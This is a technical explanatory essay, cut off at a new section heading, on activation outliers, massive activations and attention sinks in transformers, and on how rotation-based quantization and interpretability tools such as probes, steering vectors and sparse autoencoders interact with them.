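# Activation outliers, rotation-based quantization and what they show about how transformers represent information

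## What are coordinates, directions and rotations inside a transformer?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. These numbers are the model's activations, and a few of them are much larger than the rest. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) found outliers around 100 times as large as most other values.

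Engineers care about this because of quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to fewer possible values so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. Outliers make the rounding less accurate. A popular fix is to rotate the activations before rounding them, which spreads each outlier over many numbers. Rotation changes nearly every number inside the model but not its output, which is a strong hint about how transformers represent information. It also raises a practical problem for interpretability, the study of how these models work internally, because researchers build their tools on the original model, while users often run a compressed one.

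### The residual stream

A language model starts by looking up a vector for each token. The vector has d numbers, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer of the model then adds its output to this vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and every layer gets its input from it.

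Each layer has two blocks. The feed-forward block works on one token at a time. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, where x is a row of numbers and matrices multiply it from the right, the simplest version is

x ← x + g(x W_in) W_out

The matrix W_in computes new numbers from x, which is called "reading" from the stream. The function g then acts on each number separately, and the results are the block's neurons. W_out turns the neurons back into a vector of length d, which is added to x. Researchers call this addition "writing" to the stream.

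The attention block moves information between tokens. It contains several attention heads, and each head computes a query x_i W_Q for the current token i and a key x_j W_K for that token and every earlier one. The dot product of query and key (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up) gives a score for each token j. After dividing by a constant, the head passes the scores through the softmax function, which converts them into positive weights a_ij that sum to 1. What it writes is a weighted sum:

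x_i ← x_i + Σ_j a_ij x_j W_V W_O

Apart from a normalization step, all traffic in and out of the stream goes through matrices like these.

### Coordinates and directions

A stream with only two numbers might be x = (3, 4), whose coordinates are 3 and 4. A direction is any vector of length 1, and the dot product of x with a direction is how far x extends along it. Along u = (0.6, 0.8), x extends 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Along v = (−0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to u, it extends 0. With u and v as axes, the same vector has coordinates (5, 0). Changing the axes replaces two moderate coordinates with one large one and a zero, but it doesn't change the vector.

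Multiplying by a matrix converts one description into the other. If R is the matrix whose columns are u and v, then xR = (5, 0). R is an orthogonal matrix, a square matrix that preserves every length and every dot product, so (xR)·(yR) = x·y for all x and y. Equivalently, RRᵀ = I, where Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Papers on quantization call all orthogonal matrices rotations, although some of them also include a reflection and so are not strictly rotations.

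Now suppose a layer multiplies x by a matrix W. Since RRᵀ = I,

xW = (xR)(RᵀW)

Czakó, Kertész and Szénási (2025), in *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly*, use this identity to change the activations without changing the layer's output. They rotate the vector and counter-rotate the matrix, which leaves the product the same. Elhage and colleagues (2021) draw the general conclusion that the model would behave exactly as before if the whole residual stream were rotated, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it. By this argument, the choice of axes is arbitrary, and the stream has no "privileged basis", meaning a set of coordinates that the architecture singles out.

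Feed-forward neurons are different, because g acts on them one by one. Suppose g is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the input is (1, −1). ReLU gives (1, 0). If the input is first rotated 45 degrees clockwise, it becomes about (0, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and no rotation can turn that into (1, 0). For this reason, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) lists feed-forward neurons among the representations with a privileged basis and the residual stream among those without one. The paper adds that a privileged basis encourages meaningful quantities to line up with the coordinates during training but doesn't guarantee that they will.

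### The normalization step

Modern transformers rescale the vector before each block. The older method is layer normalization, or LayerNorm:

LayerNorm(x) = ((x − μ) / σ) ⊙ γ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the d coordinates of x, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the mean and kept only the rescaling:

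RMSNorm(x) = (x / RMS(x)) ⊙ γ, where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm across several models and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent. Llama 2 and other models use it.

The choice between RMSNorm and LayerNorm matters for rotation. RMS(x) is the length of x divided by √d, so a rotation doesn't change it. The learned γ scales each coordinate separately, but it is a fixed multiplication that one can absorb into the matrix that follows. LayerNorm is harder to combine with rotation because it also subtracts the mean. This removes the part of x along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which moves when one rotates the axes.

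### Rounding to a grid

The simplest quantization method is symmetric round-to-nearest. With b bits per number, the grid runs from −q to q in whole steps, where q = 2^(b−1) − 1. That is 127 for 8-bit integers (INT8) and only 7 for 4-bit integers (INT4). The step size s and the rounded value Q are

s = max_j |x_j| / q

Q(x_j) = s × round(x_j / s)

The largest value in the group sets the step for all the others. For example, if x = (0.7, −0.32, 0.18, 0.51) is quantized to 4 bits, the step is 0.1 and x rounds to (0.7, −0.3, 0.2, 0.5), which is close to the original. If the first value is 70 instead of 0.7, the step becomes 10 and the other three values round to zero, giving (70, 0, 0, 0). Values smaller in magnitude than half a step round to zero, and Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) call this range the deadzone in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*.

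Xiao and colleagues estimate that even with an 8-bit grid, which has 256 levels, a coordinate whose largest value is 1/100 of the overall maximum can use only two or three levels.

How much accuracy is lost depends on which numbers are rounded. Weights, the fixed entries of the matrices, are comparatively easy to round because they are fairly uniform in size. Rounding only the weights saves memory but no arithmetic. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) explains that the computer has to convert them back to high precision before multiplying, so any speedup comes from moving less data. Multiplying in fast integer arithmetic requires rounding the activations too, and these contain the outliers. A third target is the key-value cache, which stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model needn't recompute them. The cache grows with the length of the text, and the software rounds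 it while the model is running.

Rounding error also depends on which numbers share a step size, or scale. A per-token scale covers all d coordinates of one token, so a single outlier coordinate coarsens the grid for that whole token. A per-coordinate scale (papers usually say "per-channel") covers one coordinate across all tokens, so an outlier coordinate doesn't coarsen the grid for the others. Xiao and colleagues compared the two by rounding the activations of OPT-66B, an open language model, to 8 bits. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 69.5 percent before rounding, 32.9 percent with per-token scales and 69.4 percent with per-coordinate scales.

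Fast integer routines for matrix multiplication don't allow a separate scale for each input coordinate. Each output is a sum over the coordinates, Σ_j x_j W_jk. A scale that belongs to the token or to output column k is the same in every term, so the chip can add up integers and multiply by the scale once at the end. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounds weights with one scale per output in this way. But a scale that changes with j has to be applied to each term before the terms are added. *MUXQ* (2026) still gives this as the reason for using coarser scales. Per-coordinate scales are easier to use in the key-value cache, because a program can restore the stored numbers before using them. *GPU-Accelerated INT8 Quantization for KV Cache Compression in Large Language Models* (2026) gives every coordinate of the keys its own scale.

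### Why researchers look for directions

Interpretability researchers want to know which properties of the text a model represents, and where. They call these properties features. A feature might be that a passage is in French or that a request is harmful. The residual stream has too few coordinates for each feature to have its own. A feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, and dozens of layers share the same stream.

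Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny models to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 percent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They use the term superposition for storing more features than there are dimensions. Because the arrows aren't all perpendicular, one active feature looks like a little bit of several others. This interference is tolerable if features are rarely active together.

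*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with colours. Red, green and blue are three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each colour is the sum of these arrows, scaled by the amount of red, green and blue it contains. A dark red, with red at 1/3 and no green or blue, lands on the point (1/3, 0). A salmon pink, with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3 each, lands on the same point, so the point alone doesn't determine the colour. If colours that mix all three are excluded, the salmon pink is ruled out and each point corresponds to only one colour.

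Superposition is less cramped in high dimensions than in two. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the width of the residual stream in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, typically have a dot product of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, which puts them within a degree or so of perpendicular. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension of the space. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, in an idealized model with n features in d dimensions, a simple one-layer readout can identify the active features with high probability as long as their expected number is at most of order d / log n.

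If features are stored like this, no single coordinate will mean much, so it makes sense to look for directions instead, and there are three tools for doing this.

The linear probe reads a property from the activations. Alain and Bengio introduced it in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). One collects activations from texts that do and don't have the property and fits a direction w and a constant b so that

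P(property | x) = σ(w·x + b)

comes out near 1 for the first group and near 0 for the second, where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. According to *Undercurrent* (2026), the residual stream has become the standard place to attach one, and researchers have trained probes there for truthfulness and deception. The tool is no longer confined to research. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings shaped the ones Google now runs on its Gemini models. Their best probes, which are more elaborate than a single direction, did about as well as a language model employed as a monitor at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But a probe is only as good as its training data, and those trained on short prompts had trouble with long ones.

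A steering vector changes what the model does. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) describes the usual way to compute one, difference-in-means, which takes the average activation over prompts that show the wanted behaviour and subtracts the average over prompts that show the unwanted behaviour.

v = mean(x over wanted) − mean(x over unwanted)

x ← x + αv

The second line is the intervention applied while the model runs, and α sets its strength. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, made such a vector for backtracking, where some models drop one line of reasoning and start another. They took the average activation over backtracking passages and subtracted the average over all their data. Adding this vector made the models backtrack more on problems they hadn't seen before, and subtracting it made them backtrack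 less.

Both of these need someone to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, doesn't. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define it by an encoder and a decoder, which in row notation are

f = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = f W_dec + b_dec

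This time σ is a function such as ReLU that sets many entries to exactly zero. The rows of W_dec are the dictionary entries, and f holds the amount of each one in x. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ close to x while penalizing nonzero entries of f. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million entries for Google's Gemma 2 models. Each dictionary entry is a direction, so one can steer with it too. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered Alibaba's Qwen3 models towards refusing requests in this way.

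None of these tools gives a single coordinate any special role. This fits the theory that the residual stream's axes are arbitrary, so a coordinate should look like any other direction. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that this prediction is false in practice. Outliers are the clearest example, since they sit on particular coordinates and can stay there from one token to the next. This leaves open why single coordinates stand out if only directions matter, and what happens to the model, and to the tools made for it, when a rotation removes the outliers.

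## Which activations are outliers, and what do they carry?

Papers on quantization and interpretability use the word "outlier" for several things. Some outliers are coordinates that are large for most tokens. Others are single enormous values that appear at only one or two tokens. Still others are model weights, which don't depend on the text. Findings about one kind often don't hold for another, so it matters which kind an experiment measured.

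### Outlier dimensions

Outlier dimensions are the coordinates that are large across many tokens. Much of the early work on them concerns BERT, a language model that Google trained to fill in hidden words. Each BERT layer ends with a LayerNorm, whose learned vectors γ and β have one entry per coordinate. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) counted a coordinate as an outlier if its entries in both vectors were at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. Two of the 768 coordinates in the base version of BERT, 308 and 381, met this definition.

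They then set γ and β to zero for these two coordinates in all 12 layers, which holds both at zero in every layer's output. This changes only 48 of about 110 million parameters, but the model's loss on hidden words rose from 2.30 to 4.53. Disabling a random pair instead raised the loss only to 2.31. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell by 28 points from 84. The two coordinates mattered for different tasks. Disabling only 308 lowered BERT's score by 23 points on a test of sentence similarity and by 2 on a test of grammaticality. Disabling only 381 lowered the similarity score by 4 points and the grammaticality score by 22.

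In those experiments, the researchers disabled the coordinates after fine-tuning BERT on each task. When they disabled both coordinates before fine-tuning, the model lost only 0.7 to 2.9 points. This suggests that little of what the tasks require exists only at those two coordinates, since fine-tuning could largely make up for their loss. The positions 308 and 381 aren't special, because a copy of BERT-base from another repository has its outliers at other positions and with different signs.

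Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* and looked for a cause in word frequency. The size of a token's values at coordinates 308 and 381 correlated with the token's frequency in BERT's training data. For 381, the correlation peaked in layers 4 to 6, where disabling the coordinate also did the most harm. For 308, the correlation was strongest in the early layers, but disabling the coordinate did the most harm near the end, so frequency can't fully explain its effect. With both disabled, BERT predicted common tokens more often and rare ones less often, and its attention heads no longer concentrated on punctuation and special markers.

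To test whether frequency causes outliers, they trained smaller BERTs from scratch on altered text. With ordinary text and a separator after each sentence, disabling the worst outlier cut MNLI accuracy from 79.6 to 66.9 percent. When they swapped many common tokens for random rare ones, accuracy fell only from 76.8 to 74.4 percent. This is the best evidence for the frequency account, but the scrambled text also produced a worse model, as they point out, and a worse model may have less accuracy to lose. A third result is harder to explain. Text with about a tenth as many separators, which are among the most common tokens, produced a model with one outlier, and disabling it cut accuracy from 79.2 to 47.4 percent. They suggest that a model with a single outlier depends on it more.

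They also found damaging outliers in an image model but none in protein and audio models, whose vocabularies have only 30 to 40 tokens. That fits the frequency account, though these models differ from BERT in many other ways.

Under their definition, a coordinate was an outlier dimension only if it was large and removing it did at least five times more damage than removing others. This definition guarantees that outlier dimensions are important, and it excludes any large coordinates that the model can do without.

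*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), a paper on quantization, studied outliers in models that predict the next token. It counts a coordinate as an outlier if its activations reach a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25 percent of layers and for at least 6 percent of tokens. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six coordinates. Setting the outlier coordinates to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 percent, while doing the same to an equal number of random coordinates raised it by 0.1 percent.

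Between 6 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers affected by outlier dimensions rose from 65 to 100 percent, and the share of tokens affected rose from 35 to 75 percent. Dettmers and colleagues found that this growth was smooth when plotted against perplexity, although it looks sudden when plotted against model size. Outliers seem to depend more on how well a model predicts text than on how big it is.

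Ordinary 8-bit rounding began to fail at about the same point. In a 13-billion-parameter model, it raised perplexity from 12.45 to 16.48, even with a separate scale for each token. Keeping the few outlier coordinates in 16 bits and rounding the other 99.9 percent of values to 8 bits returned perplexity to 12.45.

### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a rarer and more extreme kind of outlier. It defines a massive activation as a single number, at one coordinate of one token, whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude in that layer's output. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the median magnitude is about 0.2 and the largest is about 2,600. For a short sentence, each layer outputs roughly 40,000 numbers, of which at most four are massive.

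Sun and colleagues saw even larger magnitudes, above 15,000, in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports magnitudes above 65,536 in Google's Gemma 3. The common 16-bit number format can't hold values that large, so the computer records them as infinity.

Massive activations occur at the same few coordinates whatever the text is about. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, they occur only at the first token, in coordinates 2100 and 4743. The 7-billion-parameter version also has them at the first period or line break, and Mixtral has them at words such as "and" and "of". *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies much the same tokens as attention sinks, which receive a great deal of attention despite having little meaning.

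In the two Llama 2 models that Sun and colleagues tested, massive activations occur outside the outlier dimensions. Using a version of the *LLM.int8()* criterion, they found 10 outlier dimensions in the 7-billion-parameter model and 25 in the 13-billion-parameter one. The definitions explain part of this separation, because a value that is large at only two tokens in a long text can't reach the 6 percent threshold. But a coordinate could still have met both definitions by being massive at the first token and fairly large everywhere else, and none in these models did.

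### Outliers in the feed-forward block and the weights

The next two kinds of outlier occur just upstream of the massive activations, at the output matrix of the feed-forward block, W_out. This matrix is also called the down-projection because it maps a long list of neurons to the shorter residual stream. The first kind occurs in its inputs, which are the neurons. Llama-type models compute each neuron as the product of two numbers read from the stream, so the result is very large when both numbers are large. The second kind occurs in the matrix itself, where some of the weights are outliers.

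An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, put all of this into one scheme. An activation is an outlier if it exceeds 1,000 times the average magnitude, and a weight is an outlier if it exceeds 1,000 times the average in its row. Their findings and those of Sun and colleagues can be combined for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2:

| Kind of outlier | Layers | Tokens | Position |
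|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier dimension | at least a quarter of them | at least 6 percent | 10 stream coordinates |
| Massive activation | 2 to 30 | the first token, and the first period or line break | stream coordinates 1415 and 2533 |
| Down-projection input | a few early and late ones | the first token and others with little meaning | a few neurons |
| Down-projection weight | the second and the last two | the same for all tokens | at the neurons and stream coordinates above |

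All the rows except the first belong to one mechanism. An and colleagues found that the weight outliers always lined up with the extreme neurons on one side and the massive activations on the other. The tokens with extreme neurons were always the ones with massive activations, and in 95 percent of cases they also received extreme amounts of attention.

In the second layer's feed-forward block, a few neurons take huge values at the first token, and large weights in the down-projection pass them on to coordinates 1415 and 2533. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the trigger to a single coordinate of such a block's input. Later layers only add to the residual stream, so the values stay there until the last layers cancel them by adding numbers of the opposite sign.

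If a few weights create the massive activations, removing those weights should also break the model. Yu and colleagues (2025) reported that it does, and called them super weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) checked this by zeroing the super weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models. Perplexity rose enormously in all five, going from 9.6 to about 42,000 in OLMo-7B, an open research model. Its accuracy on an easy science test with four answer choices fell only from 73 to 61 percent, so a broken model can still do fairly well on multiple-choice questions.

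Then they zeroed the weights with the largest magnitudes in five other models, with no measurable effect. Producing a spike in the activations therefore seems to be what matters, since a large magnitude alone doesn't make a weight a super weight. The positions of the weights that produce spikes are very stable. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in every one of 1,000 texts.

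The attention weights also have outliers, some at familiar coordinates. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) measured the total size of the weights connecting each stream coordinate to the attention block, and flagged coordinates more than four standard deviations above the average. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, coordinate 2533 stands out in the query matrices of all 32 layers. In BERT, 381 stands out in eight of the key matrices and 308 in eight of the output matrices. They propose that such coordinates are privileged channels for communication between layers. But their ablations didn't target these coordinates specifically, so this function is still a guess.

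### Does an outlier carry information?

A model can depend on an activation that carries no information about the text, so the severe damage from removing outliers doesn't prove that they carry any. For example, if a coordinate is always 2,600 at the first token, its value doesn't depend on what the text says. Later layers have still learned to work with that value, so removing it can do damage.

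Sun and colleagues changed the massive activations in two ways at the layer where they first appear. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, setting four of them to zero raised perplexity from 5.47 to infinity and cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69 to 37 percent. Setting them instead to their average values over 100 texts left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 69 percent. The model depends on these activations being present but makes almost no use of how they vary. They also vary little, with the largest averaging 2,557 and having a standard deviation of 141.

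Zeroing a massive activation also rescales the token's other coordinates, which makes the damage hard to interpret. Suppose a token has one coordinate at 2,600 and the other 4,095 at 0.2. The root mean square is about 41, so RMSNorm shrinks each 0.2 to about 0.005 before the next block. If the large coordinate is set to zero, the root mean square falls to 0.2 and each 0.2 becomes 1 instead, about 200 times larger. Much of the damage could be due to this change of scale. Replacing the massive activation with its average value avoids the rescaling.

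Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as biases, fixed terms that the model adds regardless of the input. An and colleagues disagree. They trained five versions of GPT-2, each with a different form of attention. Outliers still appeared when attention had a fixed bias or one that depended on the context. They disappeared only in the two versions that could scale the output of attention according to the context.

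I think these views are easier to reconcile than they look.

The activation is constant, but each later token can give more or less attention to the token that carries it, which changes how much attention is left for other tokens.

Outlier dimensions, by contrast, can carry information. In BERT, the value at dimension 381 varies with how common a token is. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) reports another link to frequency, in the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It counts a coordinate as an outlier if its median value over 50,000 texts was among the most extreme 1 percent of all values. Each model had between 4 and 38 of these, most of which weren't outliers in earlier layers.

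Setting the 36 outlier dimensions to zero cut next-token accuracy in Pythia-12B, an open research model, from 43.0 to 34.3 percent. It also raised the number of different tokens the model predicted from about 7,500 to 11,100. Keeping only the outlier dimensions made the model predict "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 texts.

To choose the next token, the model scores every token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of its final vector with a stored vector for that token, then picks the highest score. In Pythia, the outlier dimensions add about 5 to the score of "the", even in contexts where the model correctly predicts "States". In those contexts, the other 5,084 dimensions have to add even more to the score of "States". The outlier dimensions thus work like a constant term in favour of common words, a sensible default that the rest of the vector can override. Pythia was already overpredicting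 common words after 500 training steps, but large numbers of outlier dimensions appeared only at around step 3,000.

Five of the eight models fit this account. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, zeroing the outlier dimensions reduced accuracy by less than half a point. StableLM-12B's accuracy fell by 19 points, but its predictions became less varied rather than more. BERT doesn't fit either, since it predicted common words more often without its outliers. Macocco and colleagues attribute this to the different type of model and the different criteria for choosing outliers.

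There is good evidence that the values of massive activations are close to constant, but the evidence is weaker for outlier dimensions. The experiments on BERT and in *LLM.int8()* set the outlier coordinates to zero. This removes any information they carry, but it also removes their average value and changes the scale of everything else, so we can't tell from the size of the damage which of these changes caused it.

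### Cosine similarity and principal components

Outliers also distort the measures that researchers use to compare activations. The most common is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths:

cos(x, y) = Σ_j x_j y_j / (|x| |y|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Because it is a sum over coordinates, one coordinate that is large in both vectors can account for nearly all of it. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) call such coordinates "rogue dimensions" and argue that they obscure the quality of a model's representations.

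Two tokens could have the activations x = (20, 1, 2, −1) and y = (20, −1, −2, 1), which are exact opposites on the last three coordinates. But their dot product is 400 − 6 = 394 and each squared length is 406, so their cosine similarity is 394/406, or about 0.97. Judged by cosine similarity alone, the tokens would seem nearly identical.

In BERT, Kovaleva and colleagues found that up to 95 percent of tokens had abnormally large values at the outlier coordinates. Earlier work had shown that BERT's vectors all point in roughly the same direction. Kovaleva and colleagues think the outliers are the likely cause, because the vectors spread out more evenly when the outliers are removed.

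One remedy is to standardize each coordinate by subtracting its average over many tokens and dividing by its standard deviation. If the first coordinate averages 20 and the others average 0 with equal spread, standardizing makes x and y opposites, with a cosine similarity of −1.

Rotation removes the large coordinate but doesn't lower the cosine similarity. A rotation that mixes the four coordinates equally turns x into (11, 11, 10, 8) and y into (9, 9, 10, 12). Neither vector has an outlier any more, but the dot product is still 394 and the squared lengths are still 406. Rotations preserve all lengths and dot products, so cosine similarity stays at 0.97. The two tokens looked alike because they share a large component, and they still share it after the rotation, spread over four coordinates.

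Principal component analysis has the same problem. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next such direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. Suppose four coordinates vary independently, with variances of 100, 1, 1 and 1. The first principal component lies along the first coordinate and accounts for 100/103, or 97 percent, of the variance. After standardization, each coordinate accounts for 25 percent of the variance and no direction stands out.

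Rescaling the coordinates reduces an outlier only if it is done while the outlier is still confined to one coordinate. After an equal-mixing rotation, all four coordinates have a variance of 25.75, so standardizing them divides each by the same number, and the first component still accounts for 97 percent of the variance. Subtracting the average works equally well before or after a rotation.

A massive activation on a single token can dominate a principal component analysis. For example, if 2,048 tokens each have 4,096 coordinates with a standard deviation of 0.5, the total variance is 1,024. Changing one of these 8.4 million numbers to 2,600 adds about 2,600²/2,048, or 3,300, to that variance. The first principal component then accounts for about three quarters of the variance and only separates that token from the rest. Leaving the token out solves this, with or without a rotation.

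## How do massive activations produce attention sinks, and does a model need either?

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that the largest Llama 3.1 model gives almost 80 percent of its attention in a typical prompt to the marker that opens the text. The marker is therefore an attention sink, and first tokens like it usually carry massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how massive activations lead to attention sinks, and then trained models in which one occurs without the other.

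An early feed-forward block creates a massive activation, or spike, in a token's residual stream, where it stays until a late block cancels it. Before each attention block in between, normalization turns that token's representation into nearly the same vector in every text, and many attention heads attend to this vector by default.

### An amplifier in the feed-forward block

Sun, Canziani and colleagues number attention and feed-forward blocks in a single sequence, so Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks. Its spikes appear at block 4, the second layer's feed-forward block. In Qwen3 8B, they appear at block 14 of 72.

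Each neuron in such a block multiplies two numbers that it reads from the normalized input h. If neuron i reads along the vectors g_i and u_i, and w_ik is its weight onto output coordinate k, the block's output at k is

y_k = Σ_i w_ik × SiLU(h·g_i) × (h·u_i)

The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to 0 when z is large and negative. For spike tokens in Llama 2 7B, SiLU barely changes its inputs as a group, so one can leave it out:

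y_k ≈ Σ_i w_ik (h·g_i)(h·u_i)

Every term now contains h twice, so doubling h quadruples the output. At the coordinates with spikes, a single direction accounts for almost the whole sum, because the neurons with very large output weights have g_i and u_i nearly parallel. If s is that direction, with length 1, and λ is the combined strength of those weights, then

y_k ≈ λ (h·s)²

After RMSNorm, h has a root mean square of 1 and therefore a length of √d. (The paper absorbs the learned scale γ into the matrices that follow.) If θ is the angle between h and s, then h·s = √d cos θ, and

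y_k ≈ λ d cos²θ

The last line of the paper's derivation has λ √d cos θ instead, which mistakenly drops the square from both factors and makes the amplifier look much weaker than it is. With d = 4,096 and λ = 1, an input with a cosine of 0.8 to the trigger direction gives 4,096 × 0.64, or about 2,600, which is the size of the spikes in Llama 2 7B. The printed formula would give 51. For a random input, with a cosine of about 1/64, both formulas give about 1.

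All the spike coordinates share nearly the same s, so they rise together, and their values of λ fix the ratios between them.

The step that leaves out SiLU is the weak point. Mao and colleagues compared SiLU's inputs and outputs for the first token in six models. The cosine similarity was 0.97 in Llama 2 7B but only 0.30 in QwQ-32B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and they concluded that the approximation roughly holds only for Llama 2 7B.

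Their own derivation gets quadratic growth without this assumption. If one coordinate x of the input grows while the others stay fixed, both numbers that a neuron receives grow in proportion to x. SiLU, applied to one of them, leaves large positive values almost unchanged and reduces large negative values to nearly zero. The neuron multiplies the result by the other number, so its output either stays near zero or grows as x².

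In Llama 3.2 1B, massive activations depend on coordinate 894. In an example from Mao and colleagues, this coordinate has a value of 8.8 at the first token, while every other coordinate is below 2 in magnitude. They also fed the block random numbers. Massive activations appeared when they put the largest number at coordinate 894, but not when they put it at coordinate 0 or 1742. Their objection therefore does not refute the quadratic amplifier account, and the amplifier's trigger direction seems to lie close to a single coordinate.

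Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, attribute the spike partly to normalization. In Qwen3-4B, the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block of layer 7 enlarges the first token much more than the others, because that token's large values fall on coordinates where γ is large. They conclude that the feed-forward block generates the spike and γ regulates its size. This is compatible with the account above, which counts γ as part of the feed-forward matrices.

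### Why almost any token spikes when it comes first

A spike occurs only when the input points along s. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each token in the vocabularies of seven models at the start of a text, and between 98.4 and 99.9 percent produced spikes. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens did. The same tokens rarely produced spikes in later positions.

The meaning of the token can't explain this, but its position can. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so every head gives the token itself a weight of exactly 1, and the output of the attention block reduces to

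Σ_heads h_1 W_V W_O

This multiplies h_1 by the same matrix for every text. If that matrix pushes vectors towards s, it will do so for almost any first token. Later tokens also receive the values of the tokens before them, which weakens the push. The few exceptions among first tokens are mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose stored vectors are still close to their random initialization.

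Periods and line breaks can also produce spikes later in a text because many early heads at those positions give most of their attention weight to the token itself. This happens because the tokens' stored vectors line up with γ, which makes them unusually large after RMSNorm.

### Why the spike persists

The blocks between the early one and the late one typically add values to the spike coordinates that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike. In Llama 2 7B, block 62 then adds a value of about the same size as the spike, with the opposite sign.

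Any block in between could have done the same. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, asked why none does, and looked at how strongly each matrix reads each coordinate. Their score is

1 / (1 + r)

where r is the coordinate's squared weight in the matrix divided by the average over all coordinates. A coordinate that the matrix reads as strongly as any other scores 0.5, and one that it ignores scores 1.

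They tested four models with between 135 million and 2.56 billion parameters and took each coordinate's highest score over all layers. For the massive coordinates, the value matrices scored 0.70 to 0.78, and the query and feed-forward input matrices 0.59 to 0.66. The matrices that write to the stream scored about 0.5. In this pattern, which they call "read-blindness", blocks keep writing to the spike coordinates but read little from them, so they have little information to correct the spike. The term is rather strong, because these scores mean that the matrices that read from the stream still give the spike coordinates roughly 30 to 70 percent of the average squared weight.

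During training, read-blindness appeared before the feed-forward amplifier did. Attention blocks also wrote more to the massive coordinates than to others. Both findings are evidence that one feed-forward block is not the whole explanation.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then retrained the 1.28-billion-parameter model while forcing some matrices to read all directions equally. Perplexity rose from 14.21 in the original to 14.67 with a frozen random value matrix and to 14.24 with a trainable one constrained to stay orthogonal. Surprisingly, freezing the feed-forward input matrices instead lowered perplexity to 13.67, even though those matrices learned nothing. Massive activations persisted in each case, and the read-blindness moved to other matrices.

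### From the spike to the sink

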